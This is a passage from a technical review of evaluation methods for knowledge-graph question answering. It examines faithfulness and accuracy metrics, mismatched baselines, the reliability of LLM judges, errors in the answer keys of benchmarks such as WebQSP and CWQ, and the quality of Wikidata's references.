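- **C** answers "euro" from memory and cites the first triple along with an invented one, (Croatia, currency, euro).
- **D**, whose model dates from before 2023, answers "kuna" from memory and cites both triples.

For the last row of the table, the researchers change "kuna" to "dinar" and see whether the system's answer changes to match.

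| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and Hits@1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited triples that are in the subgraph | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Claims supported by the subgraph | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KGR weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the altered triple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and D give the same answer with the same citations, so only the last two rows distinguish them. The KGR weight can distinguish them only because the example specifies where each answer came from. If both systems were language models reading a prompt, a researcher would need the alteration to tell them apart.

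B is the only answer with both some accuracy and some grounding, so it is the only one that would get credit if Faithful-F1 were calculated question by question, even though the subgraph contradicts it. B did use the graph to find Croatia, but the test in the last row doesn't detect this because it changes only the currency.

### Accuracy and evidence in one experiment

Canedo measured answer F1 and evidence faithfulness together in 16 experiments totaling 30,841 trials. He tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 125 questions about Wikidata facts, 82 from LC-QuAD 2.0 and 43 from QALD-10.

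He had no retriever. Each question came with a gold query, a formal query that the benchmark's creators supply as the correct translation of the question. The triples that this query uses became the support path, and he added real facts about nearby entities, up to 50 triples.

In one experiment, he kept the support path and replaced more and more of the other triples with ones from an unrelated question. Four of the models took part:

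| Other triples replaced | None | A quarter | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all triples that belong to the question | 100% | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| Answer F1 | 0.579 | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Evidence faithfulness | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.888 |

Accuracy stayed flat while evidence faithfulness fell. The models' memory doesn't explain the flat accuracy, because F1 also hardly changed on the 48 questions they could not answer without a graph. A developer who tracked only F1 would have missed the decline in the citations.

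Canedo attributes the decline to models citing irrelevant triples more often. That doesn't fit his definition, under which any triple in the prompt counts as faithful, even an irrelevant one. If his program applied that definition, the models must have cited more triples that weren't in the prompt.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Canedo had the models list their evidence before answering, evidence faithfulness rose by 0.028 and F1 fell by 0.021.

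He then replaced the whole subgraph, including the support path, with one from another question. He tested this with a strict prompt, which told the models to use only the provided facts, and a looser one, which let them add their own knowledge. These are the F1 scores for all six models:

| Subgraph | Strict prompt | Looser prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
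| None | 0.035 | Not tested |

Canedo attributes the strict prompt's very low F1 score, 0.005, to models declining to answer. A faithful model should decline when the facts it is given are irrelevant, but under F1, declining scores the same as a wrong answer. Canedo also concludes that models don't detect a wrong subgraph, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Settling the point would require counting how often the models declined.

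The same caution applies to the test with no facts in the prompt. The score fell from 0.299 to 0.035 when the strict prompt replaced a simple instruction to answer as well as possible. This is a large loss of accuracy, but a perfectly faithful model would have scored zero.

The looser prompt's 0.231 came almost entirely from questions the models could already answer without a graph. With the unrelated triples, GPT-5 scored 0.387, compared with 0.334 with no graph, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027. The runs without a graph used a different prompt, so these differences may not be due to the triples alone.

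### Unmatched baselines

Researchers compare a system against a baseline, usually the same model without the graph. In his first analysis, Canedo used the strict prompt for the runs with a graph and the simple instruction to answer for the runs without one. The graph appeared to help on questions with one or two hops and hurt on longer ones, so he concluded that graphs written as text interfere with multi-hop reasoning.

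He later retracted this finding because the two sets of runs differed in their instructions as well as in their facts. When he used the strict prompt for both, the harm disappeared. His reported differences imply the scores in the last column here:

| Hops | Graph, strict prompt | No graph, strict prompt | No graph, free to use memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
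| 3 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A researcher who removes the facts can easily make the mistake of also deleting the instruction to use only the provided facts, since it seems pointless without them.

The matched comparison isolates the effect of the facts, but its baseline is very weak, because a model restricted to the provided facts can hardly answer when given none. A user choosing between a strict graph system and the model alone would still want to compare the first and last columns, where the model alone does better at three and four hops. The error was to attribute that whole difference to the graph. Canedo also notes that the retraction doesn't prove graphs never hurt. With the looser prompt, models with the graph scored 0.425 at four hops, still below 0.55, though there were only 12 such questions and the prompts again differed.

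Baselines must also be tested on the same questions. In another experiment, Canedo gave models either the support path alone, 25 triples or 50. On the 77 questions common to all three groups, F1 was 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730, with no reliable difference. The scores for the full groups were 0.591, 0.737 and 0.649, which made removing irrelevant triples seem harmful. But the full groups contained different questions, because his program had left a question out of a group whenever its subgraph had fewer triples than the target, and the questions in the 25-triple group were easier.

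Canedo could not determine how much the strict prompt lowers accuracy when the subgraph is correct, because the result depended on the scoring method. The strict prompt required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the looser one allowed any format. His scoring program looked for that line first and, if it was missing, used a backup method to find the answer in free text. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the looser one with the backup method on and 0.039 higher with it off, and both differences were statistically significant.

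The prompt determines the format and the program reads the two formats differently, so more trials would not help. Canedo proposes requiring the same format under both prompts and checking that the program reads the answers to both equally well.

### Limits of subgraphs built from gold queries

Gold queries let Canedo control exactly what each model received, but his results don't carry over directly to working systems. His subgraphs contained either the whole support path or none of it, whereas a real retriever often finds part of it. Irrelevant triples did little harm in his experiment when the path was complete, but a developer who loosens a retriever's settings may not get the same result.

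A subgraph built from the gold query may not contain the answer either. Among questions that don't ask for a count, only 92 of 117 subgraphs contained every correct answer, and at four hops only 4 of 11 did. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the subgraph included facts about Alexander von Humboldt because entity linking had chosen the wrong person.

The test also can't separate the effects of the number of hops and the source of the questions, because all the one- and two-hop questions came from LC-QuAD 2.0 and all the longer ones from QALD-10. The falling scores in the first column of the last table may therefore reflect longer paths, harder questions or missing answers.

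### How reliable are model judges?

Claim-by-claim scores depend on the language model used as the judge. Es and colleagues found in 2023 that their method agreed with human annotators 95% of the time. Their test was easier than scoring a single answer, because the judge only had to pick the more faithful of two answers, one of which was written without access to the source text.

Recent studies often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two judges agree on a share *p*ₒ of cases and would agree on *p*ₑ by chance, then

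κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the faithfulness of the same 220 answers. They agreed on 78.2%, which sounds good, but κ was only 0.353. Judges who call most answers faithful will agree often whatever they read, and these figures imply about 66% agreement by chance. The paper therefore reports rankings and differences between systems instead of absolute scores.

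Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, and compared GPT-5.4's scores with those of human raters on a scale from 0 to 2. The average scores for whether the retrieved text supported the answer were almost the same, 1.667 and 1.632, but κ was 0.400. GPT-5.4 gave higher scores for correctness, averaging 1.442 against the humans' 1.240, and κ was just 0.144. A developer could reasonably use such a judge to estimate the average level of support, but not to decide which individual answers to trust.

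Other studies found better agreement. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with human annotators on 80.4% to 95.0% of claims. Some disagreement came from different standards, since GPT-5.2 rejected as overstated 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The two annotators agreed on only 87.8% of the claims both had labeled, so no judge could have matched both perfectly.

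*Averaging Bias* (2026) had an annotator check individual sentences in summaries against their source documents. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, on up to 29%.

An error rate of 10% matters a lot when unfaithful claims are rare. Suppose 95% of a system's claims are faithful, and the judge is wrong about 10% of faithful claims and 10% of unfaithful ones. The measured rate is

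0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

So the system looks much worse than it is. Of the 14% of claims that the judge flags, about two-thirds are actually faithful.

The judge's reliability can also depend on the retriever. *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026) found that agreement between judges on the same 300 cases halved when the researchers changed the model that turns text into numbers for the search. A developer who has validated a judge should therefore check it again after changing the retriever.

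Judges do better on some narrower tasks. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested how well models judge whether two graph entries refer to the same entity. The models' agreement with human annotators (κ) ranged from 0.743 to 0.871, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest, but the paper also found a systematic bias in the scores.

Knowledge graphs help avoid some of these errors. A program can check whether a cited triple is in the subgraph and can usually recognize a short answer such as "Swiss franc". Judges are needed mainly for long answers and for deciding whether several triples together support a claim.

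### The smallest useful set of tests

A test can separate accuracy, faithfulness and reliance by running the model twice on each question. In the first run, the model receives the original subgraph, and the researcher checks its answer against the answer key for accuracy and against the triples for faithfulness. In the second run, the researcher replaces the answer in the subgraph with a plausible alternative. If the model's answer changes to match, this shows that it relies on the subgraph.

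A third run, with a necessary triple removed, shows whether the model declines when the subgraph is insufficient. Pham and colleagues' matched graphs already include all three versions. For the currency question, the results might look like this:

| Original | Euro changed to Swiss franc | Currency removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | Swiss franc | Declines | The model relies on the graph and notices the gap |
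| Euro | Swiss franc | Euro | It follows the graph but fills gaps from memory |
| Euro | Euro | Euro | It answers from memory |
| French franc | French franc | French franc | It mistakes the former currency for the current one |

The first three models are indistinguishable on the original graph, where each gives an accurate and faithful answer.

The prompt and the required format should be the same in every run, and the prompt should let the model decline to answer. It also helps to ask each question once without a graph, letting the model use its memory, to find out which answers it already knows. This run should be used only to sort the questions, because using it as the baseline for a strict graph system would repeat Canedo's mistake.

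With 400 questions, a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way, and with 100 questions by about ten. Repeating the test with an irrelevant triple altered would show how many of the changed answers are noise.

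## What do benchmarks measure when their answer keys are wrong?

All these tests score accuracy against an answer key, and the keys of the most widely used benchmarks contain many faults. Researchers usually produce a key by running a query on a knowledge graph, so a high score shows that a system agrees with that graph, and a true answer that contradicts the graph counts as wrong.

### How researchers make an answer key

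WebQSP is based on an older set, WebQuestions, which took its questions from Google's search suggestions and its answers from crowd workers paid to find them on Freebase's website. *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) replaced those answers with queries. Five annotators who knew Freebase well picked the entity in each question, the relation that leads from it to the answer, and any further conditions. For "who voiced meg on family guy?", an annotator might pick the character Meg Griffin and the relation "actor", then add that the series is *Family Guy* and the performance is a voice role. Software turned these choices into a SPARQL query, and the answer key is whatever that query returned from the last version of Freebase, from August 2015.

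The annotators had to write queries that would return the right answers "if the [knowledge base] is complete and correct." They were responsible for what each query meant, but not for Freebase's facts. In a check of 50 questions, an expert's queries returned a completely correct set of answers for 94% of the questions, while the crowd workers' answers were completely correct for 66%.

Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built CWQ from WebQSP's queries. Their program might start with a query for Robert Pattinson's films, add the condition that Erwin Stoff produced the film, and run the longer query on Freebase to get the answer. It also used templates to generate a clumsy question, which a crowd worker rewrote as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" Any mistake in the WebQSP query carries over into CWQ.

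The effect of a fault on the score depends on where it arises. Suppose a system retrieves from the same graph that produced the key:

| Fault | Score for an answer that follows the graph | Score for a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The graph is wrong or out of date | Right | Wrong |
| The query doesn't mean what the question means | Usually wrong | Usually wrong |
| The graph lacks some of the answers | Right | Wrong if it names only a missing one |

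If developers update the graph but keep the old key, an answer can be both faithful and true and still count as wrong.

### An audit of 16 datasets

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 questions and their answers from 16 datasets. Two people reviewed each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged only 57% of the pairs correct on average. The textbook formula gives an uncertainty of about 10 points either way for a sample of 100, and up to 13 for a sample of 60. Here are some of the results with their rough intervals:

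| Dataset | Pairs checked | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.33% | 44–55% |
| QALD-9-Plus | 60 | 63% | 51–76% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | 60 | 45% | 32–58% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 60 | 38% | 26–51% |
| GrailQA | 60 | 30% | 18–42% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% | 10–30% |

The samples are too small to rank most of these datasets, but they do show that the problem is serious. The paper also has a few numerical slips. Its listed rates average 56%, it elsewhere gives MetaQA's rate as 25%, and its 98.67% for the FreebaseQA dataset can't come from the stated sample of 60.

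Some keys contain an answer of the wrong kind. For "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?", WebQSP's key is "2005". Others are out of date, such as the key that gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Others are incomplete. For a question about which fossil specimen dates from the Eocene, GrailQA accepts only *Darwinius masillae*, although many fossils would qualify.

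In other cases the question is flawed. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could be about any of several athletes or a character in *The Great Gatsby*, and "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer.

CWQ's automatic construction also introduces errors. One question asks which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband", and the keyed answer is Brad Pitt. *Notes from My Travels* is a real book by Angelina Jolie, although Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't exist. The original query was probably for the husband of the book's author, and the conversion to English garbled it, so the question can't be answered as written even if the query was correct.

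FreebaseQA did best in the audit. It starts with existing trivia questions and answers, rather than with the graph, and matches them to triples in Freebase. However, the questions are easy, and GPT-4o answered 90.39% of them correctly without a graph.

### What the audit leaves open

The 48% of WebQSP pairs that the audit found faulty includes poor questions as well as wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many pairs had each fault, so the audit doesn't show how many answers are false. The distinction matters because a system can score well against an outdated key by following an old graph, while an ambiguous question mostly adds noise.

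The audit's 52% is also far below the 94% that Yih and colleagues found. They checked only 50 questions, but the confidence interval around 94% runs from about 84% to 98%, so chance can't explain the gap. The two teams probably applied different standards. Yih and colleagues had already removed questions they considered ambiguous or unanswerable, and they checked the rest when Freebase was nearly current. About nine years later, Zhang and colleagues compared the answers with the facts at that time and were stricter about wording.

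WebQSP scores also show that systems get credit on many faulty questions. With Li and colleagues' retrieved subgraphs, GPT-4o-mini gave at least one answer in the key for 90.1% of the questions. If only 52% of the pairs are sound, at least 38% of the questions earned credit despite a fault. A system can get credit when the key is incomplete by naming one of the listed answers, or when the key is outdated by reading the same outdated graph. Models may also have seen the benchmark's answers in training.

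The auditors were sometimes wrong or incomplete. WebQSP lists 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but that was the year of his debut. Zhang and colleagues correct this to 1995 but omit his second return in 2001. They don't report how often the two reviewers disagreed, so it's hard to tell how much the percentages depend on who judged the answers.

### Generating questions with a query check

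Zhang and colleagues also built KGQAGen-10k, the benchmark used in the tests in *MissDiag*, from a recent copy of Wikidata. Their program starts from an important topic, such as the Nobel Prize, and collects about 15 neighboring entities. GPT-4.1 judges whether the resulting triples are enough for a question of at least two hops. If they aren't, it names entities to explore, and the program adds 10 to 15 neighbors of each. Once the subgraph has enough triples, GPT-4.1 writes a question, the answers, the supporting triples and a SPARQL query. In the paper's example, the question is which Nobel Peace Prize nominee founded the International Volapük Academy, and the answer is Johann Martin Schleyer.

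The program then runs the query on Wikidata. Let *A* be the answers the model wrote and *Â* the answers the query returned. The program accepts the question if

*A* = *Â*

If they differ, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the query up to three times, and the program discards the question if they still don't match. The program kept 10,787 of the 15,451 generated questions. Zhang and colleagues inspected 300 of these and judged 289 (96.3%) correct, with an interval of about 94% to 98%.

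The 11 defective questions show how a query can pass the check without matching the question. One asks which man fathered Wu Yingxiong, married Chen Yuanyuan and led a revolt in 17th-century China. The answer is Wu Sangui, but the key also includes the Kangxi Emperor, whom he rebelled against. The query probably returned participants on both sides of the revolt. Another asks for an artist, but the key gives the title of a painting.

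The rewriting step may make this worse, because it changes the query to fit the answer and the model is instructed to avoid filters unless strictly necessary. The model can therefore loosen a query until it returns something. The paper's appendix also describes a weaker check than the one in the main text, in which *A* and *Â* only have to overlap, so an incomplete list of answers could pass.

It is still worth checking the reference queries. *GGC* (2026), which tests a method for correcting queries, found that the reference queries for 43 of the 513 test questions in SciQA, a benchmark about scientific research, would not run. Fixing only the questions does little if the queries are wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found that the error rate in Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark for queries on ordinary databases, fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%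 after its maintainers rewrote many questions for clarity.

Even a query that matches the question perfectly can return a wrong answer if the graph's data is wrong. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that require finding an entity, looking up its properties and doing a calculation. When expert annotators checked the questions, they traced 30 errors, or 35% of the total, to stale or incorrect data in the graph. Rerunning the query would return the same wrong data, so the stored facts need to be checked against an outside source.

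Storing the query makes an answer key easier to maintain, because researchers can rerun the query whenever the graph changes. They can't update WebQSP's key this way, because its queries run on Freebase, which no longer receives updates.

### Benchmarks with known answer subgraphs

WebQSP and CWQ don't record which triples are needed to answer each question, so Li and colleagues trained SubgraphRAG on shortest paths. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) shows that these paths can be misleading. One of its questions asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, who is a saint. Gregory is also a saint, so the shortest path to the answer is a single triple about him, not his grandchild. On four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths were needed to answer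 the question.

The GTSQA benchmark has 32,099 questions and records the triples needed to answer each one. GPT-4.1 produced the questions, answers, triples and queries from parts of a 2015 copy of Wikidata. A program then ran the queries on Wikidata as of July 20, 2025, and rejected any question whose proposed answer was not among the results or whose triples were no longer in Wikidata. Only about 10% to 25% of the candidates reached the final dataset.

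The answer key contains everything the Wikidata query returned, including answers the model missed. One question asks who directed the Italian film, originally in French, that was based on *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*. GPT-4.1 had proposed Fernando Cerchio. The query also returned Henri Decoin, who directed a different film that fits the description, so the key lists both directors. If a third such film were missing from Wikidata, its director would be missing from the key too.

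Cattaneo and colleagues also made sure that answering a test question requires every entity it mentions. They excluded questions like their example, which asks what instrument Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish both play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so a system could ignore Geffen's child and still answer correctly.

Because GTSQA records the triples needed to answer each question, researchers can evaluate retrieval separately from the final answer. With GPT-5-mini writing the answers, SubgraphRAG retrieved 79% of the needed triples and answered 78% of the questions correctly. Reasoning on Graphs retrieved 55% of the triples and answered 67% of the questions correctly. GPT-5-mini alone answered 31% correctly.

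Human annotators reviewed 150 of the test questions. For 92% of these questions, both annotators agreed that the question matched or mostly matched its query. This is decent evidence that the queries capture the questions' meaning, but the annotators didn't check whether Wikidata's facts were true.

Cattaneo and colleagues also found that in 9.4% of KGQAGen-10k's test questions, the answer appears in the question itself, which a check of factual correctness can easily miss. In 70.8% of test questions, the entity the program built the subgraph from is one of the answers. Zhang and colleagues gave this entity to graph systems as their starting point, so in most cases the search began at an answer. Their comparison of those systems is therefore unreliable, even if the answer keys are 96% correct.

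### Matching an answer to the key

A correct answer key can still produce a wrong score if the scoring program compares only the wording. WebQSP's key for "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so under exact matching "Australian dollar" counts as wrong. Another benchmark's key gives the Earth's diameter as "1.2742e+07" with no unit, so "12,742 km" would also count as wrong.

"Exact match" can also mean different things. Cattaneo and colleagues accept an answer if the key's wording appears anywhere in the model's output. This rule would accept "Mobile, Alabama" where the key has "Mobile", but also "the franc, not the euro" where the key has "euro".

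Zhang and colleagues propose LLM-Assisted Semantic Match (LASM), in which GPT-4o-mini reviews any answer that fails the exact match and decides whether it means the same as the answer key. On FreebaseQA, LASM raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.4% to 95.7%. Because GPT-4o-mini reviews only failed answers, its mistakes can raise a score but never lower it.

The choice of matching method also changes how much the graph seems to help. Here is GPT-4o's accuracy on KGQAGen-10k:

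| What the model received | Exact match | LASM |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Question and supporting triples | 82.5% | 84.9% |
| Apparent benefit of the triples | 37.2 points | 30.7 points |

A model that reads the triples can copy the exact name that the key uses, while a model answering from memory has to guess the wording. Under exact matching, the graph therefore raises scores partly by supplying the right spelling. Cattaneo and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GPT-5-mini as the judge instead. Scores rose by about three to five points for most models without a graph, but by only one to three points for systems with one. The ranking of the systems barely changed.

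Semantic matching can't correct errors in the answer key. If the key lists Humala as the president of Peru, a judge that follows it will reject the name of the actual president. If the judge accepts that name instead, it is relying on information from outside the key, so the score no longer measures agreement with the key.

### Reading results on WebQSP and MetaQA

Outdated keys can exaggerate the benefit of a graph. Suppose the graph and the key have the same outdated answer to 10 of 100 questions. A model that answers from memory and knows the current answers scores zero on these ten. If it receives the graph and follows it, it scores ten out of ten. Measured accuracy rises by ten points, although ten true answers have become false. Some of the improvement from 71.0% to 90.1% that Li and colleagues measured on WebQSP may come from such questions, but the audit doesn't show how much.

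Rankings also depend heavily on the benchmark. These are the percentages of questions for which each system gave at least one answer in the key, with GPT-4o-mini writing the final answers:

| System | WebQSP | CWQ | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 92.2 | 75.8 | 49.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | 90.5 | 63.5 | 61.6 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 87.3 | 75.0 | 32.9 |
| Reasoning on Graphs | 85.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
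| Think-on-Graph | 82.6 | 68.5 | 45.7 |

Cattaneo and colleagues attribute the differences partly to faulty answer keys in WebQSP and CWQ. But GTSQA's questions are also harder, and more than 30% need at least three hops, which the tested version of Graph-constrained Reasoning can't follow. Separating the two causes would require correcting the older answer keys and scoring the same answers again.

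Outdated facts affect Dell'Oro's experiment with altered WebQSP graphs less, because the expected answer is a name he inserted. Wrong and incomplete keys still affect it, because he used the keys to decide which entity to replace. If a key gives only one of two valid answers, the other stays in the graph unchanged, and a model that gives that answer is marked incorrect even though it followed the graph. The same questions appear in every version, so many of these faults should affect all versions similarly. The drop in score after an alteration is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

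MetaQA, the source of Li, Han and colleagues' film questions, did worst in the audit. Its age explains some of its low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues faulted a list of release years for films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby* partly because it lacked a 2023 film, but the dataset dates from 2017. However, *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions* had already reported a high rate of incorrect answers to MetaQA's two- and three-hop questions in 2019.

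Li, Han and colleagues used only one-hop questions, for which there is less evidence of errors. But their labels still depend on the answer key. If the key omits one of a film's genres, a model that names that genre counts as hallucinating. Random errors of this kind would make their detector look worse than it is. If the errors are concentrated among films with several genres, the detector could instead learn to recognize those films and appear to detect hallucination.

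## What must be added before a faithful answer can be taken as true?

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key only measures how often a system is right on average, so someone who receives a single answer needs another reason to believe it. If the system matched the question correctly and copied the triples intact, a faithful answer is true as long as the stored facts behind it are true. Developers can check those facts against evidence from outside the graph. They can also let the model depart from a fact that looks wrong, which gives up some faithfulness in the hope of more true answers.

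### What a provenance record contains

*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) explains how Wikidata stores references, using the painter Diego Velázquez as an example. His dates of birth and death are separate statements that link to the same reference, which points to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary. A reference can also include a web address and the date someone retrieved the page.

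About 60% of references give a direct web address. The rest identify the source indirectly, for example by a catalogue number or a link to another Wikidata entry. If that entry is only for a whole book or the English Wikipedia, a reader can't easily find the passage that contains the fact.

A retrieval date is different from the dates for which a fact holds. A page on Croatia's currency retrieved in 2019 was good evidence for the kuna then, but it can't show which currency Croatia uses now. For facts that change, the retrieval date mainly shows how old the last check is.

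Wikidata's rules require that readers can verify a statement, which is weaker than requiring that it be true. Wikidata can include conflicting statements if each has a reference, and common knowledge, such as the fact that the sun is a star, doesn't need a reference.

A program can look for two values where only one is possible, such as two birth dates for one person. Such a conflict shows that at least one value is wrong, but not which one. Relations like "capital" can have different values at different times, so the program must compare dates before it reports a conflict. A single false value conflicts with nothing, so a graph that contains only Roku's old address would pass.

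### How often Wikidata's references support its facts

In *Towards Automated Technologies in the Referencing Quality of Wikidata*, Hosseini Beghaeiraveri put the share of Wikidata statements with references at about 70%, when Wikidata had just over a billion statements. Amaral and colleagues examined references in six languages. They used scripts to check the sources that return machine-readable data and had five crowd workers judge each of the others.

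The source supported the statement in 91.7% of cases, but only 67.0% of the references were authoritative, meaning that they led to a kind of publisher that Wikipedia's guidelines consider reliable. Between 59% and 67% of references must therefore have been both supportive and authoritative. The authoritative share was 95% for Dutch and 91% for English, but 52% for Japanese, where many references lead to Wikipedia.

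These figures are from 2021, give the six languages equal weight, and leave out statements without references, so they don't describe Wikidata as a whole. Still, nine in ten is a decent rate for a single fact. If an answer needs two triples and failures are independent, the chance that both references support their statements is about 84%.

A reference to Wikipedia also adds no independent evidence if a bot copied the fact from the cited article, because finding the fact there only confirms the copying.

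*RQSS* (2024), a scoring system for references, gives parts of Wikidata an average of 0.58 out of 1, with lower scores for completeness and verifiability than for accuracy. Checking references by hand is slow, so *ProVe* automates it. The program extracts text from the cited source, turns the triple into a sentence, selects the most relevant passages and checks whether they support the sentence. It was right 87.5% of the time on sources with plenty of text, but a program that approved every reference in Amaral and colleagues' sample would have been right 92% of the time. *ProVe*'s F1 of 82.9%, averaged over supported and unsupported statements, is better evidence that it can detect bad references.

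### Can language models validate stored facts?

A model can also judge a fact directly, from memory or from a web search. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, tested this on 13,530 facts from three collections. The five models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-4o mini and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the web search, a program turned each triple into a sentence and several questions, sent them to Google and gave the model passages from the best pages. It excluded the graph's own sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia facts, so that a fact would not be confirmed by the source it came from.

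The table gives the range of F1 scores for detecting false facts. A model scores high only if it finds most of the false facts and rejects few correct ones.

| Collection | Facts that are correct | From memory | With web evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.71–0.74 | 0.80–0.90 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.29–0.36 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.01–0.02 | 0.02–0.03 |

FactBench's false facts are altered versions of correct ones, so nearly half the collection is false. False facts are much rarer in the samples from real graphs, and the models were nearly useless at finding them there.

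Part of the reason is that false facts are rare. In the YAGO sample, about 14 of the 1,386 facts are false. A model that caught 80% of the false facts and wrongly rejected only 10% of the correct ones would flag 11 false facts and 137 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be mistaken. Newer models would surely do better, but the problem gets harder as the graph gets more accurate. On a graph that is 99% correct, even a model that caught every false fact would have to wrongly reject no more than about 1% of the correct ones for at least half its warnings to be right.

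Web evidence helped much less on DBpedia than on FactBench. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's wide variety of relations makes good evidence harder to find. The DBpedia facts also date from 2015, which may matter because a recent page can contradict something that was true then.

A model's verdict is therefore a poor reason to delete a fact, but it can help decide which facts people should check first, much as in the sampling method of Marchesin and colleagues.

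### Correct facts that no text supports

Some systems fill gaps in the graph. In Generate-on-Graph, for example, the model writes missing triples from memory. An obvious safeguard is to accept a new triple only if some text supports it. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* tested this on WebQSP and CWQ, after a program had deleted known triples from the graphs. The researchers could check whether each filled-in triple matched the original graph, and separately whether any text supported it.

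Of the filled-in triples that matched, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage, even after a search of all 6,040 Wikipedia articles in the collection for any that mentioned both entities. A second language model then judged whether those articles stated the fact. For (English, spoken in, Cyprus), the two names appeared together only because an article mentioned James II of Cyprus.

The search did not combine evidence from several articles or look beyond this collection, so a wider search might find support for more of the facts. But the result is good evidence against treating unsupported facts as false. In one set of results, 96% of the matching triples lacked support, the same share as among the triples that did not match.

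This study counts a filled-in triple as correct only if it is in Freebase, so triples that repeat Freebase's errors count as correct and true triples missing from Freebase count as wrong. The study therefore compares a graph with a collection of text, and doesn't show how many unsupported facts are true of the world.

The paper's own system, TGComplete, verifies a fact or abstains. Suppose its search reaches a gap such as (Cupertino, time zone, ?). It retrieves five passages, and the model extracts a candidate answer from them. The system then calculates

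score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × entailment

Agreement rises from 0 to 1 with the number of separate articles that mention both entities together. Entailment is 1 if the model judges that the passages support the triple, 0.6 if it is unsure and 0 if it judges that they don't. The system accepts the triple if the score is at least 0.5. A positive judgment is enough for acceptance, a negative one always leads to rejection, and an uncertain one needs some agreement between articles. After a rejection, the system searches up to twice more with the same threshold and leaves the gap unfilled if those searches also fail.

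It also rejects any candidate that contradicts the stored value of a relation the researchers treat as having only one value, such as "capital" or "spouse". This check keeps the stored value even if it is out of date. If a graph still listed Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan, the system would reject Astana, the capital since 1997.

Here is how TGComplete compared with Generate-on-Graph when the program deleted crucial triples with a probability of 40%:

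| | CWQ: Generate-on-Graph | CWQ: TGComplete | WebQSP: Generate-on-Graph | WebQSP: TGComplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted triples that match a deleted one | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Accepted triples with support, according to a separate judge | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Rejected triples that were correct | none rejected | 24.4% | none rejected | 50.2% |
| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

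TGComplete accepted better triples, but it also rejected many correct ones. The separate judge, using a stricter standard, found no support for more than 80% of the triples TGComplete had accepted, so labelling them "verified" would badly mislead users. The system's own checking model was small, and it was more lenient than the separate judge towards triples the system had proposed.

Rejecting so many correct facts did not detectably change accuracy, although with 300 questions per set, a difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The researchers explain this by showing that few answers needed the unsupported facts. In three of the four tests, 95% to 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any unsupported filled-in triple, and in the fourth, TGComplete on WebQSP, 91% did not.

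Those answers may still have lacked support. On CWQ, no path in the graph reached about 30% of the correct answers, even with the filled-in triples, so the model must have supplied them itself. They count as independent of unsupported triples only because they didn't come from the graph. For the others, the test required only that some path reach the answer, and a path can reach the right answer without establishing it, as in the example of Niall Ferguson's wife.

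### What an audit of the evidence can establish

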